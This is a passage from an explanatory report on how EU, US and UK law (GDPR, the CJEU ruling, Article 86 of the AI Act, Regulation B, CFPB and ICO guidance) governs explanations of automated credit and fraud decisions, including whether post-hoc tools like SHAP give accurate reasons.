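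The CJEU held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The explanation has to let her understand which of her data the company used, and the company must provide it even if its system is complicated. The CJEU added that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. If the company's "equal weighting" result differed from the actual one, the company also had to explain how it reached the actual one.

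Like the "equal weighting" account, the income reason fails this test because it describes something other than what produced the refusal. The reason about her address is a counterfactual explanation, the kind of statement the CJEU said could be sufficient. An observer can find and check it with queries alone.

A statement about one fact might not be enough by itself, because it doesn't tell the applicant which other data the classifier used. The bank could add a list of inputs, but the CJEU left it to the national court to decide what is enough. The judgment also describes a right to an explanation of both the mechanism and its result. An observer that sees only inputs and outputs can't describe the mechanism, so the bank or its supplier may have to add a general description of how the classifier works.

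A surrogate would be riskier. If its rules refuse the woman because of her income, those rules are not the principles actually applied, even if the surrogate's output nearly always matches the classifier's. The judgment doesn't discuss surrogates, and a court might accept a close one as a simplification. The bank would then need evidence that the surrogate is accurate for applications like hers, not just on average.

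### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when doing so would reveal a company's trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes the required information contains a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU interprets EU law but leaves the dispute to the national court (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

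This procedure partly addresses the concern that a company will choose the reason that suits it best. CK can't test whether an explanation is true, but an authority that holds the formula can recalculate her score. The expert had wanted CK to have enough information to check the explanation herself. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum, so a person may receive a short explanation that someone else verifies.

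A bank that rents its classifier may not have the formula either. It could query the classifier to find a counterfactual, which would tell the applicant something accurate while revealing little about the supplier's model. But if the applicant disputes the reason, the bank may need the supplier's help to show an authority how the classifier works, which is a good reason to require that help in the contract.

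### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions made solely by automated means. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* can also apply when a person makes the decision on the basis of an AI system's output. It covers the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure (point 2). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The affected person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in reaching the decision and of the decision's main elements.

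The duty to explain falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, not the company that built it. The bank would therefore owe the explanation even if it rented the classifier. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it matters most when a loan officer makes the final decision.

Annex III includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness but, as quoted in Glacis' *Annex III Classification*, excludes "AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, a law firm's commentary on the European Commission's draft guidelines, also notes this exception. An applicant refused credit could therefore rely on Article 86, but a cardholder whose payment set off the bank's fraud classifier generally could not.

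The starting date of Article 86 is not entirely clear. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the Act's high-risk rules. For the systems in Annex III, it moved Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, so the article has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

But the provision that classifies a system as high-risk is in the postponed part. Under the same regulation, the Act covers operators of high-risk systems already in use before Chapter III's starting date only if the systems' designs change significantly on or after that date. Read literally, this would exempt the bank from Article 86 for a credit classifier that it put into service before December 2027 and did not significantly redesign afterwards. An applicant who asks for an explanation in late 2026 can point out that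 Article 86 is already in effect, but the bank has a serious argument that it doesn't yet have to give one.

When Article 86 does apply, an observer's reason can provide at most part of the required explanation. The applicant can't learn what role the classifier played from either the income reason or the address reason. She needs to know whether the bank refuses everyone who scores below 0.60 or a loan officer can overrule the score.

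If a loan officer makes the decision, an incorrect reason for the classifier's score may become a correct reason for the decision. Suppose the classifier recommended refusing an applicant, the observer gave the reason as "income too low", and the officer agreed and refused her for that reason. Income would then be a main element of the bank's decision, although it had almost no effect on the score. An honest explanation would have to mention both the recommendation and the observer's reason that persuaded the officer. The bank could give that explanation only if it had recorded what the officer saw.

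### The US duty to give principal reasons

The US rule is older and more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must either give its reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The reasons for a refusal "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

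The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons a lender gives to accurately describe the factors it "actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system can't leave out a principal reason, even if it would puzzle the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is specific enough. The commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

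By this standard, the bank should give the refused applicant "length of residence" as a reason, even if "income" sounds more sensible. The classifier took income as an input, but the tests provide no evidence that it was a principal reason. The rule is less demanding than the GDPR in one respect, since the bank doesn't have to describe the classifier's logic or what would have changed the result. An observer that reliably identifies the main factors could therefore supply everything the statement of reasons needs.

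The commentary even describes two acceptable ways to choose the factors, although it leaves lenders free to use others. Both suit a scorecard, which awards points for each factor and adds them up. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who just passed, or with the average among all applicants, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. Suppose the bank had used a scorecard with a passing score of 100:

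| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 35 | 40 | 5 | 55 | 20 |
| Time at address | 10 | 27 | 17 | 25 | 15 |
| Credit already in use | 35 | 35 | 0 | 40 | 5 |
| Total | 80 | 102 | 22 | 120 | 40 |

If the bank gave only the top reason, it would be "time at address" under the first comparison and "income" under the second. Both methods are acceptable, so the lender's choice of comparison group can determine which reason comes first. If the bank gave up to four reasons, the applicant would probably see both.

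The comparison with all applicants gives the same result as SHAP on this scorecard. When a score is a plain sum of separate factors, the Shapley value of factor j is

φ(j) = applicant's points for j − average points for j

With all applicants as the baseline, the three SHAP values are −20, −15 and −5, which are the shortfalls in the table with the sign reversed. This match depends on each factor adding to the score separately, which often isn't the case in a complex classifier. It therefore doesn't show that SHAP is an approved method for every credit model.

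### The withdrawn US guidance on complex models

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency responsible for Regulation B, stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders using complex algorithms still had to give specific and accurate reasons, and could not use a model too opaque for them to do so. In a footnote, the CFPB noted that post-hoc explanations, the kind an observer produces, approximate a model. Lenders must be able to validate that approximation, which the CFPB said may not be possible with less interpretable models.

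Altering applications, as the bank did, is one way to validate a reason, and here it showed that the income reason is wrong and the address reason is right. A lender that printed the observer's first suggestion without such a test would have had no evidence that the suggestion was accurate.

The CFPB withdrew Circular 2022-03 on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, through *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists Circular 2023-03 among them. That circular had warned lenders not to pick a reason from the CFPB's sample forms if it did not accurately reflect the real one. The agency's *Withdrawn Guidance* list still included Circular 2022-03 in June 2026.

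Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, a law firm's summary, gives two general grounds for the withdrawal. The CFPB reasoned that guidance that went beyond the law was unlawful, so nobody was entitled to rely on it, and that it should reissue lawful guidance only if necessary to reduce the burden of compliance. Neither ground implies that the agency had changed its mind about the accuracy of post-hoc explanations. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) reports that the notice described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

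The withdrawal did not change the Equal Credit Opportunity Act or Regulation B, so a lender in late 2026 still has to give accurate principal reasons. The lender no longer has current CFPB guidance on how to test an observer. Courts may still hear the circular's arguments, and the NCLC (2025), a consumer law organisation, published advice for lawyers on using the withdrawn documents in consumer lawsuits.

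### UK guidance on explanation tools

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives much more practical advice on observers in *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*. It calls them "supplementary explanation tools" and includes LIME, SHAP, counterfactuals and surrogates among them. The ICO describes many of these tools as "imperfect approximations" and warns that relying on them too heavily may be misleading. The guidance helps organisations comply with data protection law but doesn't add to it.

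The ICO advises organisations to use a black box only if explanation tools can make it understandable enough for the setting and the risks. For social or demographic data, it tells them to prioritise an interpretable model and avoid black boxes. It also says that the standards for justifying credit and loan decisions largely require fully transparent systems. The bank would therefore have to defend its choice of a black box for credit applications before it defended the observer's reasons.

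If the bank uses a black box, the ICO suggests fidelity as the main goal for the tools, meaning a reliable and accurate approximation of the system's behaviour. A surrogate with high fidelity can still give false reasons, so the bank would better meet the purpose of the guidance by testing individual reasons. This fits one of the ICO's own questions, which is whether the organisation has established through testing that its tools are informative rather than misleading.

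The guidance recommends combining several tools to show how the model works, how its variables interact and what changes would alter the result. For the refused applicant, the bank could explain that length of residence lowered her score, that three years at her address would have led to approval, and that income made almost no difference. The ICO also expects organisations to tell staff and the people affected that such tools give only a partial explanation. The bank could reasonably add a note that "this explanation may be incomplete" to the address reason, but the same note would not correct the income reason, which the bank's own tests contradict.

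### When an analyst reviews the alert

An internal fraud alert may not trigger any of these duties. Take the customer on holiday whose card set off an alert because of a payment terminal. An analyst sees the reason "$1,900 spent abroad", checks the card's history and lets the payments through. The bank has not refused her anything, so it doesn't owe her an explanation of a decision. The law also lets the bank give the analyst only a pointer to part of the record as a reason, or no reason at all.

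Even if the analyst blocks a payment, the duties may not apply:

- **GDPR:** The right to information about the logic involved requires a decision made solely by automated means. An analyst who genuinely considers the case takes the decision out of that category.
- **EU AI Act:** The credit scoring category in Annex III excludes fraud detection.
- **Regulation B:** Refusing to authorise a card payment in a shop does not normally count as adverse action.

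The analyst's review makes this difference under the GDPR only if it is real. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that this applies when another company "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with someone. The case concerned a score that one company supplied to another, so it doesn't settle how the law treats an analyst inside a bank. But a bank would have a weak defence if its analyst blocked every flagged card after a glance at the screen. UK law now uses a similar test, treating a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it.

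A cardholder who has no right to a reason may still have a right to information. The CJEU treated Dun & Bradstreet's credit profile of CK as personal data that CK could ask to see, and a cardholder might use the same argument to request a fraud score stored under her name. The ICO also expects organisations to be transparent even when a person makes the final decision. It gives fraud detection as an example of a case where the output itself may need explaining, because a customer may not understand what it means for a system to place her far from other people based on her transactions.

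If the bank later closes the customer's credit card account because of suspected fraud, Regulation B can require it to state the principal reasons, because closing an account can be adverse action. "$1,900 spent abroad" was harmless as a suggestion of where the analyst should look, but if the bank copies it into the letter to the customer, that spending must actually be why the bank closed her account.
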